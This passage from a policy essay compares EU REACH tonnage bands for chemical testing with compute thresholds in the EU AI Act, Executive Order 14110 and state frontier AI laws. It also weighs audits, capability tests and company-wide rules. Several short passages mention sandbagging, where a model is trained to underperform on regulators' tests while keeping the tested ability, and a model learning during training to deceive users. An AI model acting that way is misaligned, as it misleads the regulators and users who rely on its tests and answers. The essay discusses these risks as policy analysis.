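Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. New York's legislators considered requiring one, but the final version of the RAISE Act omits it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of public documents. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the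 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The Illinois framework duty also starts in 2028, a year after the rest of the law. The delay probably makes little difference, since most developers large enough to be covered will already need a framework under California and New York law.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with section 10, including whether it follows its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to test a model. A framework might set the bar for calling a model dangerous so high that almost no model reaches it. If the developer applies that bar consistently, the auditor could find full compliance, although the report might still criticise the developer's controls.

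In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose more demanding audits, in which auditors would verify developers' safety claims using confidential information and choose their own measures, instead of only validating tests the company has selected. They describe four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out serious deception. Current practice reaches the first level at best, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. The level an Illinois audit reaches will depend largely on how auditors interpret the access the law gives them.

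### Executive Order 14110

The first American threshold of this kind was in Executive Order 14110. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and a successor can revoke it. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and the results of red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

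The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second and very fast connections between the machines. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

The order required developers to report red-team results but did not set a standard test for all models. In Ansari's view, it showed that governments can run a reporting system based on compute, although nobody established how accurate the reports would be if a developer wanted to mislead. The order has since been revoked, so developers no longer have to report under it.

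### How the duties compare with REACH

Of these laws, only the EU AI Act directly requires developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. The state laws require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. Illinois adds an outside check that they have done so. Executive Order 14110 also mainly required disclosure.

None of the state laws mentions REACH, so the comparison below is an outside one.

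| | REACH | EU AI Act | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps by size | Four: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year | Two: 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP | One: 10^26 operations, with more duties for large firms | One: the same as California and New York |
| What each step adds | More and longer studies, plus a safety report from 10 tonnes | At 10^23, documentation, a copyright policy and a training data summary; at 10^25, notification, evaluations, adversarial tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Basic release information and incident reports; for large firms, a published framework and risk summaries | The same, plus a yearly audit for large firms from 2028 |
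| Named tests | Yes, with set methods | No, although the developer must evaluate the model | No | No |
| Who reviews the result | ECHA checks that every dossier is complete and examines some in detail | The AI Office, which can order its own evaluation | State officials review incident reports, but nobody has to approve the framework | The same, plus an auditor that the developer pays |
| Whether marketing depends on it | Yes, the firm needs a registration number first | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No safety approval; in New York, large firms must file an ownership statement | No safety approval; large firms must file an ownership statement |

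The biggest difference is in the tests. Article 13 of REACH requires firms to use methods that the Commission or ECHA recognises. For the 90-day study, laboratories usually follow OECD test guideline 408. They give the substance to at least ten male and ten female rodents at each of three or more doses and compare them with an untreated group. The guideline lists the organs to examine. Under good laboratory practice, a set of quality rules, the laboratory keeps records that inspectors can check. ECHA can therefore see whether a firm did the study properly, and a toxicologist can compare two substances tested in different laboratories.

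Two developers of AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can produce evidence that is much harder to compare. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one developer might give it multiple-choice questions about virology, while another might measure whether it helps untrained volunteers complete harmless laboratory tasks. Both are evaluations, but a good score on the questions is weak evidence that a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

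Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses a plain request may comply after a hundred rephrasings, or once someone gives it better tools. The EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to use up-to-date methods to draw out what a model can do, which is comparable to REACH's requirement that tests use high enough doses. The state laws have no equivalent rule.

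Legislators had good reason to leave AI developers some choice of tests. The OECD has refined its animal studies over decades, but a question set that was difficult for last year's models may be too easy for this year's. If these laws had specified particular AI tests, some would probably be obsolete by now. Someone still has to judge whether the developer chose well. In the EU, the Commission can reject a weak evaluation or arrange its own. In California, officials can penalise a large developer that breaks its framework or misleads the public about it, but the law gives them no standard for deciding whether the tests in that framework are good enough.

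## The case for sorting by size

Supporters of size thresholds argue that size is one of the few things a regulator can check before it has any safety evidence. EU lawmakers came to this view on chemicals after an earlier law, which required proof of risk first, produced very little data.

### Why the EU chose volume for chemicals

The EU tied chemical testing to sales volume before REACH. From 1981, EU law divided chemicals into "existing" substances, which were on the market by September of that year, and "new" ones, which came later. Under Directive 67/548/EEC, a firm had to test a new substance before selling more than 10 kilograms of it, with more testing required at 100 kilograms and at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the white paper that first proposed REACH, describes this schedule. Tests at the lower volumes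 were mostly for immediate harm from brief exposure, while those at the higher volumes covered long-term exposure, reproduction and cancer.

Existing substances had no such schedule, although they made up more than 99% of the total volume on the market. The Commission estimated that about 30,000 of them were sold in amounts above 1 tonne. National authorities had to assess the risks themselves, and they had selected about 140 of these substances for a full assessment. They could demand new tests only after showing that a substance might present a serious risk, and the Commission wrote that without test results it was "almost impossible to provide such proof".

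Systematic testing had led to about 70% of new substances being classed as dangerous in some way, from irritating skin to causing cancer. If the share was similar among existing substances, as the European Commission assumed, about 21,000 of the 30,000 were dangerous. Hazard was a poor way to decide what to test first, because nobody knew which substances were dangerous, and a list of them would not have been much shorter than the full list.

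Officials could use volume to decide which chemicals to examine first. Suppose they can have only one of two untested solvents examined this year, one sold at 5,000 tonnes and the other at 5. As far as anyone knows, the two solvents are equally likely to be dangerous. The first probably reaches far more people, so an undiscovered hazard in it would do more damage. The Commission pointed to asbestos, benzene and the insecticide DDT, which industry had used in large quantities before anyone understood the harm they caused.

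In the white paper, the European Commission proposed the four bands that REACH now uses, for both new and existing substances. It also wanted to raise the 10-kilogram threshold, because the cost of testing was discouraging firms from inventing new and often safer chemicals. A firm with a new solvent had to pay for tests almost at once, while a competitor could keep selling thousands of tonnes of an old, untested one.

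Volume also set the order of work. Firms would register existing substances above 1,000 tonnes by 2005, those above 100 tonnes by 2008 and the rest by 2012, though substances of particular concern could have earlier deadlines. REACH kept the order but moved the deadlines to 2010, 2013 and 2018. The European Commission expected about 80% of the 30,000 substances to need only registration. Authorities would examine the data on about 5,000 substances above 100 tonnes, and on some below that. About 1,400 would need special permission for each use because of their hazards, whatever their tonnage. Under this plan, officials would choose which substances to examine largely by volume, then decide whether to restrict them based on what they found.

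A modest majority in Parliament supported the plan. The European Parliament's *Human health, environment, sustainable development* (2001) records a vote of 242 to 196, with 35 abstentions, for a report that welcomed registration above 1 tonne. Most of the later argument was about the lowest band. The Commission received more than 6,000 responses to its 2003 consultation on a draft, and industry, some governments and many trade partners objected to the cost for low-volume chemicals. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003), a copy of the notes to the formal proposal, the Commission responded by reducing the tests for chemicals in the 1 to 10 tonne band and dropping the safety report for them.

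The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) argued that this lighter regime would help small firms in particular "without diminishing the protection of health and the environment". That is true only if low volumes mean low exposure, but five tonnes of a fragrance, at one gram per can, is enough for five million air fresheners.

Governments cut the duties in this band further in 2005. The UK Presidency's *REACH*, a revised draft that Britain proposed while chairing the Council of the EU, would require firms at 1 to 10 tonnes to supply full data only if a substance met simple criteria for concern. Otherwise they would submit whatever data they already had. The final law has a similar concession for substances that were on the market before REACH.

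Lawmakers explained their choice of volume in the recitals of REACH, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2007) reprints in full. According to recital 34, data requirements should rise with volume because volumes "provide an indication of the potential for exposure of man and the environment". That indication can be wrong, and potential exposure may never happen. According to recital 25, firms should also have to assess their substances only above a certain volume, "to enable them to carry the associated burden". These two reasons usually support the same requirements, but a multinational that makes two tonnes of a substance could easily afford more tests than its band requires.

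### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make a similar case for AI. They argue that a regulator can know a model's training compute at the right time and at little cost, and that compute is related closely enough to danger to show the regulator where to look, though they do not claim that it measures danger.

Training compute is linked to risk through several steps. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower loss, meaning they make smaller errors when predicting data, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and more people are likely to rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these steps is exact. Risk also depends, for instance, on how many people want to use a model to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler consider the link between compute and risk the most important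 reason for using compute as a threshold, and also the most disputed.

Their point about timing is stronger. Developers can estimate the compute of a large training run before they begin, and some precautions are useful only if they start that early. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after training cannot prevent a theft that happened during training. Capability tests come too late for such precautions, since there is no model to test until training is under way. The number of users, another commonly suggested measure, is known only after release.

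Outsiders can also check compute without learning a developer's secrets. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, and it can confirm this without seeing the model's design or training data. A regulator checking a capability score would need access to the model and might have to repeat the tests. So far the advantage is mostly theoretical, because regulators still rely on developers' own figures, and a developer that trains on its own chips has no cloud company to confirm them.

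Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on the regulator's test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect, a tactic known as sandbagging. If it cuts training compute instead, it will generally get a weaker model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms gradually let developers do more with less compute, but regard this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion.

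They derive a rule for what a threshold should trigger from these strengths and weaknesses. A cruder measure should trigger lighter and more reversible duties. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as tight security, can begin at the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Other duties should not depend on compute at all. For example, hiring software that discriminates against women does the same harm however little computation went into it.

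The EU AI Act is slightly too strict by this rule, because developers whose models pass 10^25 FLOP must also reduce risks and secure those models. Heim and Koessler thought the code of practice could solve this by linking particular safeguards to test results.

They cite precedents from other fields, but not REACH. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and only then studies the site in depth. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

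### Sparing small developers

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with a compute threshold. He asked whether the state should instead evaluate "the system's actual risks". Transformer's October 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that somebody would then have to evaluate every system. That would mean thousands of costly tests, nearly all on models that were never likely to be dangerous, and many start-ups could not afford them. With a threshold that rises over time, only a handful of the largest developers would have to test.

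The essay is mainly about abilities that no model has yet, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. It argues that these will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A regulator can therefore set the threshold just above the current generation, have the next one tested, and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing. This is a reasonable way to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears. It is less useful a few years later, when better algorithms may give much smaller models the same ability, and Transformer does not solve that problem.

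Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and a fourth author restated the case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* in 2025, after President Trump had revoked the first American threshold. They add universities and individual researchers to those whom a threshold spares, since training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually takes specialised hardware. Like Heim and Koessler, they want the threshold to be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and the law to include a way of updating it. They also cite Microsoft, a company that such a rule could cover, which suggested in 2023 that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate.

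Legislators have not always relied on compute alone to protect small firms. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the version of SB 1047 that reached the governor applied to new models only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million. The later state laws add a revenue test for their heavier duties. Chips become cheaper every few years, so smaller firms will gradually be able to afford enough compute to cross a fixed threshold.

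### What a cheap test saves

The chemical and AI arguments have the same economic logic. A regulator has to apply the sorting test to everything, while only the products above the threshold need the full evidence. The total costs can be written as follows:

cost of testing everything = N × E

cost of sorting first = (N × S) + (n × E)

Here N is the number of products, n is the number above the threshold, E is the cost of full evidence for one product and S is the cost of sorting one.

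Evaluating 1,000 AI models for safety at $200,000 each, both invented figures, would cost $200 million. If working out a model's training compute costs $500, and only the 20 models above the threshold are evaluated, the total falls to $4.5 million. If the regulator instead sorts the models with a short capability test at $100,000 each, and again selects 20, the total is $104 million, of which $98 million is spent on models that the short test clears.

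For chemicals, sorting by size costs even less compared with gathering the evidence. A firm already knows how many tonnes it makes, whereas the European Commission estimated in 2001 that the basic set of tests would cost about €85,000 per substance. Sorting also reduces animal testing, which was one of the Commission's reasons for not testing every substance as fully as possible.

These sums exclude the harm from whatever the cheap test misses. If the $100,000 test would have caught one catastrophic model below the compute threshold, the extra $99.5 million might have been well spent. The case for sorting by size therefore depends on the proxy being reasonably accurate as well as cheap.

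### The objection that size is only a proxy

Critics object that neither tonnage nor compute shows whether a particular product is dangerous, and conclude that legal duties should depend on the danger itself.

Defenders agree that size is an imperfect proxy for danger, but reply that nobody knows the danger until the evidence exists, and the threshold is there to get that evidence. Many health services similarly use age to decide which women to invite for breast screening, although age does not show who has cancer. Treatment depends on what the scan and later tests find. The EU's record with existing chemicals is the best evidence for this reply, because authorities had to show a likely risk before they could order tests, and they completed very few assessments.

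The reply works against anyone who wants regulators to measure the danger first, but regulators can know more than size early on. A chemist can see that a molecule resembles a known carcinogen before anyone has tested it, and a manufacturer knows whether its substance will go into toys. The European Commission wanted authorities to examine substances with worrying structures even below 100 tonnes, and it allowed for earlier registration of substances meant for consumers. Executive Order 14110 did something similar for AI by setting a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for other models.

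## The case for sorting by hazard, capability or use

Critics of size thresholds accept that regulators need some way to decide what to examine first. They argue that regulators should look for signs of danger, such as a chemical's structure and uses or an AI model's abilities, and that size is a poor guide to these. They disagree on what should replace size thresholds, with some wanting less testing than a threshold would require and others wanting more.

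### Industry's objection to tonnage

While the EU was drafting REACH, chemical industry bodies argued for setting priorities by risk and use instead of tonnage. Suppose one firm makes 1,500 tonnes a year of a solvent for sealed equipment, where a few dozen trained workers might come into contact with it. Another makes 8 tonnes a year of a fragrance for household sprays. REACH's standard requirements include several reproductive studies for the solvent and none for the fragrance, although far more people breathe in the fragrance. Officials who ranked substances by exposure would start with the fragrance, and the solvent's maker might avoid its most expensive studies.

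Sorting by use is practical because a firm can describe a substance's uses before it runs any tests. But uses only indicate exposure, and risk also depends on the hazard that the tests are supposed to reveal. Exposure is also harder to check than tonnage. A firm that sells through distributors may not know who uses its product, and firms save money on testing by describing exposure as low. Uses can also change after a regulator has excused a firm from a test.

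Industry and environmental groups still disagree about how much data REACH should require. Cefic, the European chemical industry's main association, has published a ten-point plan to simplify the law. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, opposes the plan. EEB's *Debunking CEFICs simplification agenda* (2026) argues that many of the proposals Cefic presents as technical improvements would weaken the rules that generate hazard data. This is an opponent's account, and it relies partly on a leaked document.

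### Dangerous substances in small amounts

Environmental and health groups make the opposite complaint, that a dangerous substance can escape adequate testing because firms make little of it. They have asked for fuller data at 1–10 tonnes, where the standard requirements include no study of repeated doses, reproduction or foetal development. A firm could therefore sell 9 tonnes a year of a substance that damages fertility, meet every requirement, and never run a test that could reveal the damage. Twenty such firms could sell 180 tonnes a year between them without triggering a 28-day repeated-dose study.

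Some substances do harm in tiny amounts. In a Canadian lake experiment, ethinylestradiol, the synthetic oestrogen in many contraceptive pills, caused a fish population to collapse at about 5 nanograms per litre. One tonne would bring 200 cubic kilometres of water to that concentration, more than twice the volume of Lake Geneva. Makers don't have to register ethinylestradiol under REACH for use in medicines. But an industrial chemical of similar strength could do great damage at a volume for which REACH requires few tests, and the short tests on water fleas and algae would probably miss a hormonal effect on fish.

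The European Commission accepted part of this argument in its 2020 chemicals strategy, which promised data requirements that would let authorities identify every carcinogen on the EU market, whatever its volume. Faulkner (2026) reports in *European Commission Puts Plans to Tighten Chemical Regulations on Hold* that by May 2026 the Commission had abandoned the planned revision of REACH, citing industry pressure and economic concerns.

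Campaigners also complain that firms and officials neglect their existing duties. In a public letter that June, Ten Brink and Jensen (2026), who lead EEB and the Health and Environment Alliance, wrote that firms had not updated 16% of dossiers for a decade. EEB's *Options for improved implementation, enforcement, and modernization of REACH* (2026) asks the Commission to meet its own legal deadlines. Polymers are exempt from registration at any tonnage, and the environmental charity CHEM Trust wants their makers to report basic safety information to ECHA. These complaints complicate the case for fuller data at 1–10 tonnes, since requiring more studies would achieve little if firms let their dossiers go out of date.

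### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere at the time. She points out that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

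That example is weaker than it looks because it compares the models by parameters rather than compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula for dense models, Falcon took about five times as much compute, though it has 22 times as many parameters. A rule based on compute would still rank the weaker model as the riskier one.

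Hooker attributes such results to better data, training methods and model designs. Ansari adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it similar abilities with much less compute.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it use more computation each time it responds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering and released in September 2024. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this extra computation could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, although the gains eventually level off. A regulator could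 try to count this computation too, but the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given level of compute. Researchers can forecast a model's loss (its error in predicting text) fairly well, but they cannot tell from a lower loss when a particular ability will emerge. Performance at writing code has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Many of these forecasts are based on fewer than 100 models. She concludes that lawmakers had no scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a neighbouring number.

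Ball and Ramakrishnan note that supporters of California's SB 1047 chose 10^26 to cover the next generation of models, whatever those models could do. That reason does not require a scientific finding that danger begins at 10^26, but it means the number goes out of date.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care because the distribution of birth weights barely changes. Where a distribution shifts quickly, she prefers a relative measure, like the EU's poverty threshold of 60% of median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for specific risks, and examine the top 5–10%. They could rank specialised models, such as those for biology, separately. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes a similar proposal based on regularly updated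 benchmarks.

With 400 models in a year, Hooker's rule would select between 20 and 40. If developers released 4,000, mostly minor variants of existing models, it would select 200 to 400, even if the number of dangerous models had not changed. A developer also couldn't know in advance whether its model would be in the top group, since that depends on what its competitors release. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by setting the cut-off from the previous year's scores, but the developer would still need to finish and test the model to know whether it was above the cut-off.

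### The California report

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the rules largely agree on duties such as risk assessment and disclosure but differ on what to govern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, addresses that question by dividing possible thresholds into four types.

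| What the rule measures | Example | When the developer knows the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small firms with influential models; may catch large firms that are only trying out AI |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updates |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After development | Experts do not agree on which tests to trust |
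| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know who uses them |

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to begin with the purpose of the law. If they want to protect start-ups, they can exempt firms with few employees or low revenue. If they want to prevent misuse, they can use the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If they are worried about widespread disruption, they can count users.

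They then ask lawmakers to consider when a firm can know the result, how easily the firm can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. For example, a law cannot require a developer to handle training data carefully if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. They also warn that a rule can fail if firms alone decide whether it covers them, citing experience with an earlier AI policy in New York.

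Bommasani and colleagues advise regulators not to rely on compute alone. If regulators use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter. Heim and Koessler recommend almost the same role for compute, so the two positions are closer than they appear in public debate. Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on replacing the measure, and want laws to include a way to stop using compute altogether as well as a way to raise the threshold.

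### Rules based on use

A model's danger also depends on what people do with it. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging the risk of electricity by its wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or run through a loose live wire. A language model that searches a historical archive can do little harm, but a similar one that summarises hospital notes could leave out a patient's allergy.

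Rules based on use can apply very widely, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advert.

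Use-based rules also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will probably not be able to detect this and may themselves be deceived.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

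They argue that much of the danger comes from a company's conduct rather than any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training technique from theft, or to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together, each below a compute threshold. It might also have one model that can act independently but lacks knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker one that has it. The two could be more dangerous together than alone.

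A company-wide rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which is often unclear because developers constantly adjust, retrain and combine their models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and how it had tested for them.

Some advocates of regulating the whole company compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next. Industrial chemicals are more like drugs in this respect, so the argument is probably weaker under REACH.

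Ball pointed out in an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that firms try to reduce compute even without a law because it is a cost, whereas few firms try to become smaller. This supports a threshold based on revenue more than one based on research spending, which is also a cost. A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan would treat companies under common control as one, as banking law does, but REACH lets each subsidiary register its own tonnage.

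The laws in California, New York and Illinois already combine the two approaches by pairing a compute threshold with heavier, company-wide duties for large developers.

### Testing a model to decide whether to test it

Rules based on capability are circular. If a law requires safety tests only for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a law would give developers a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, because a developer that never finds one never triggers the duties. EU officials faced the same circularity with existing chemicals before REACH.

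Regulators could require a cheap screening test for every chemical. As an invented example, suppose 500 of 10,000 low-volume chemicals damage fertility, and a computer model or cell test identifies 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The screening would flag 400 dangerous chemicals and 950 harmless ones, so firms would run 1,350 full studies instead of 10,000. It would miss 100 dangerous chemicals, but a rule based on tonnage alone would miss all 500 if they all stayed below 10 tonnes.

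A regulator could require a short set of tests on every new general-purpose AI model. This would remove the incentive to avoid testing, but sandbagging would still be possible, and the results would come too late for precautions during training. Heim and Koessler want capability thresholds to supplement compute thresholds, not replace them.

Public benchmarks are another option, since many developers already publish their results and outsiders can often check them after release. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. They admit this would miss a specialised model with one dangerous ability but poor general scores, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. They also say that proxies such as compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable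 for companies.

Duties on every large developer avoid the circularity more completely. A company knows its planned spending before it trains a model, and it must comply whether or not it finds anything dangerous. But this is still a size threshold, applied to the company instead of the model, and it has the same kind of gap as a tonnage band. A small firm with a dangerous model could escape the duties, much as a firm that makes 9 tonnes of a toxic chemical escapes most of the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer for dangerous AI systems outside the leading companies. They would want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse if such systems became common.

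## The case for size thresholds with hazard-based exceptions

A regulator can also use size and hazard together. Tonnage or compute sets the duties when little is known about a product, and evidence of danger can override them. Heim and Koessler come close to this position when they ask for capability thresholds to supplement compute thresholds.

Size thresholds with hazard-based exceptions let a regulator apply the default without any safety evidence but still consider such evidence when it exists. REACH already has several exceptions of this kind. The EU AI Act has one for models below the compute threshold that look dangerous and another for models above it that do not.

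### Annex III and the smallest tonnage band

Annex III of REACH covers substances that were on the market before REACH and that a firm makes or imports at 1 to 10 tonnes a year. It determines whether the firm must supply all the information in Annex VII or only the physical and chemical properties. New substances always require all the Annex VII information.

REACH Online's *Annex III*, an unofficial copy, gives two situations in which an existing substance needs the full set:

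- The substance is likely to cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, or to meet the EU's criteria for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things.
- The substance has dispersive uses, particularly in consumer products, and is likely to meet the criteria for any official health or environmental hazard class.

A firm can judge what is "likely" without testing the substance. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) tells firms to look at other companies' registrations and hazard notifications, existing experiments, and test results for similar chemicals. Firms can also use a (Q)SAR, a computer model that predicts a substance's effects from its molecular structure.

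ECHA counts any use by consumers, or by professionals outside industrial sites, as dispersive. It also counts industrial use, unless that use is limited to a few sites with rigorous containment. *Criteria for Substances Registered in Quantities Between 1 and 10 Tonnes* (2020) includes a 2018 amendment that extended the criteria to nanoforms, which are versions of a substance made of extremely small particles.

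Suppose a firm makes 5 tonnes a year of an old substance used in household furniture polish, which is a dispersive use. If the computer predictions and the data on similar chemicals all suggest that the substance is harmless, it meets neither of the Annex III criteria. The firm submits the physical and chemical properties, any other data it already has, and a record of the checks it made. It doesn't have to test the substance on bacteria, water fleas or algae.

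Now suppose a computer model predicts that the same substance causes skin allergies, and a close chemical relative is known to do so. Consumer use and a likely hazard together require the full set, so the firm must run the allergy tests and everything else in Annex VII. If it sold the substance only to two factories that used it in sealed equipment, it would again owe only the reduced set, despite the allergy prediction. A prediction that the substance causes cancer would require the full set even for that limited use, unless the firm had data showing the prediction was wrong.

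However, the exception requires only the studies in Annex VII. If the computer model predicted that the polish ingredient damages fertility, the firm would have to run those studies, including a test on water fleas, but none of the standard ones examines fertility.

When the UK Presidency proposed this scheme in 2005, it expected only a limited number of low-volume substances to need the full set of data. Partly for that reason, it added tests of acute toxicity, biodegradation and algal growth to the set. However, the European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) counted 9,520 substances registered at 1 to 10 tonnes at the end of 2019, and firms had supplied the full set for 9,264 of them. For the other 256, under 3%, firms had supplied only physical and chemical data.

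Warning signs under Annex III are not the only possible explanation for the 97% figure. For 3,520 of these substances, at least one firm had also registered above 10 tonnes, so much of the data already existed. New substances never qualified for the reduced data set. Firms also had a financial reason to supply the full set. HSENI's *REACH Annex III*, an explainer from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, notes that a full data set can exempt a firm from the registration fee. Still, the figures suggest that the concession matters much less in practice than it did in the negotiations.

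### Following up a worrying result

Column 2 of the annexes can require more studies when an earlier one gives a worrying result. If the bacterial test on the polish ingredient finds mutations, the firm must do further mutation studies. A firm with a clean result would not need those until it reached 10 tonnes.

Column 2 works similarly for repeated doses. Suppose a firm at 12 tonnes runs the 28-day study and finds liver damage even at the lowest dose. The firm cannot identify a dose that does no harm, so it must propose a further study, such as the 90-day study that would otherwise become due at 100 tonnes.

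These exceptions are probably the best targeted in REACH, because they depend on test results for the substance itself rather than on a prediction. But a test can trigger them only for the effects it measures, and a firm at 5 tonnes does not have to run the 28-day study that would reveal liver damage.

### Substance evaluation

Authorities can also demand data that no annex requires, through a procedure called substance evaluation. ECHA and the member states first choose substances for a rolling plan, based on hazard, exposure and tonnage. They can count the combined tonnage of all registrants, so a substance could be chosen because twenty firms each make 9 tonnes of it. One member state then examines each substance. If it needs more information, it drafts a decision requesting it, and the registrants can comment. A committee of all the member states must agree unanimously before ECHA adopts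 the decision, and registrants can then appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal.

The board has limited what authorities can ask for, according to Fasey and Bolzonello's *Decisions of the Echa Board of Appeal* (2020). Andrew Fasey was a member of the board when he co-wrote the article. ECHA must show three things:

- The substance poses a potential risk, because it may be hazardous and people or the environment may be exposed to it.
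- That risk needs clarifying.
- The new information has a realistic chance of leading to better safety measures.

ECHA doesn't have to prove that the risk is real, since that is what the new study is for. If the evidence of hazard is strong, or the hazard is severe, ECHA needs less evidence of exposure. For the polish ingredient, a credible prediction of fertility damage, together with daily use in people's homes, might justify a reproductive study at 5 tonnes.

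Tonnage still limits the use of this power. All registrants of a substance share the cost of an evaluation study, whatever their volume, so a 5-tonne firm might have to help pay for a study that REACH requires only from its 500-tonne competitor. The board has therefore held that authorities should normally obtain missing standard studies through a compliance check, which examines whether a dossier contains the required data.

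Authorities use substance evaluation infrequently. By the end of 2018, they had put 352 substances on the rolling plan and completed 94 evaluations, according to *Report REACH Evaluation*, a critical study of the procedure. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) reports that from 2021 to 2025, authorities began an average of 7.2 new evaluations a year and concluded 24.2. Over the same period, firms registered an average of 361 new substances a year.

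ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025* reports that authorities finished evaluating 14 substances that year and recommended further safety measures for 12. This high proportion suggests that they choose their cases well, but it may also mean that they rarely evaluate a substance until the evidence against it is strong. An agency that investigated weaker suspicions would clear more substances, but it would probably also find some dangers sooner.

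### Authorisation and restriction

The strictest controls in REACH have no general one-tonne minimum. Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as carcinogens and chemicals that persist and build up in living things. ECHA first adds a substance to the Candidate List, and the European Commission may later move it to the authorisation list. After a set date, firms need permission for each use, whether they use 50 kilograms a year or 50 tonnes.

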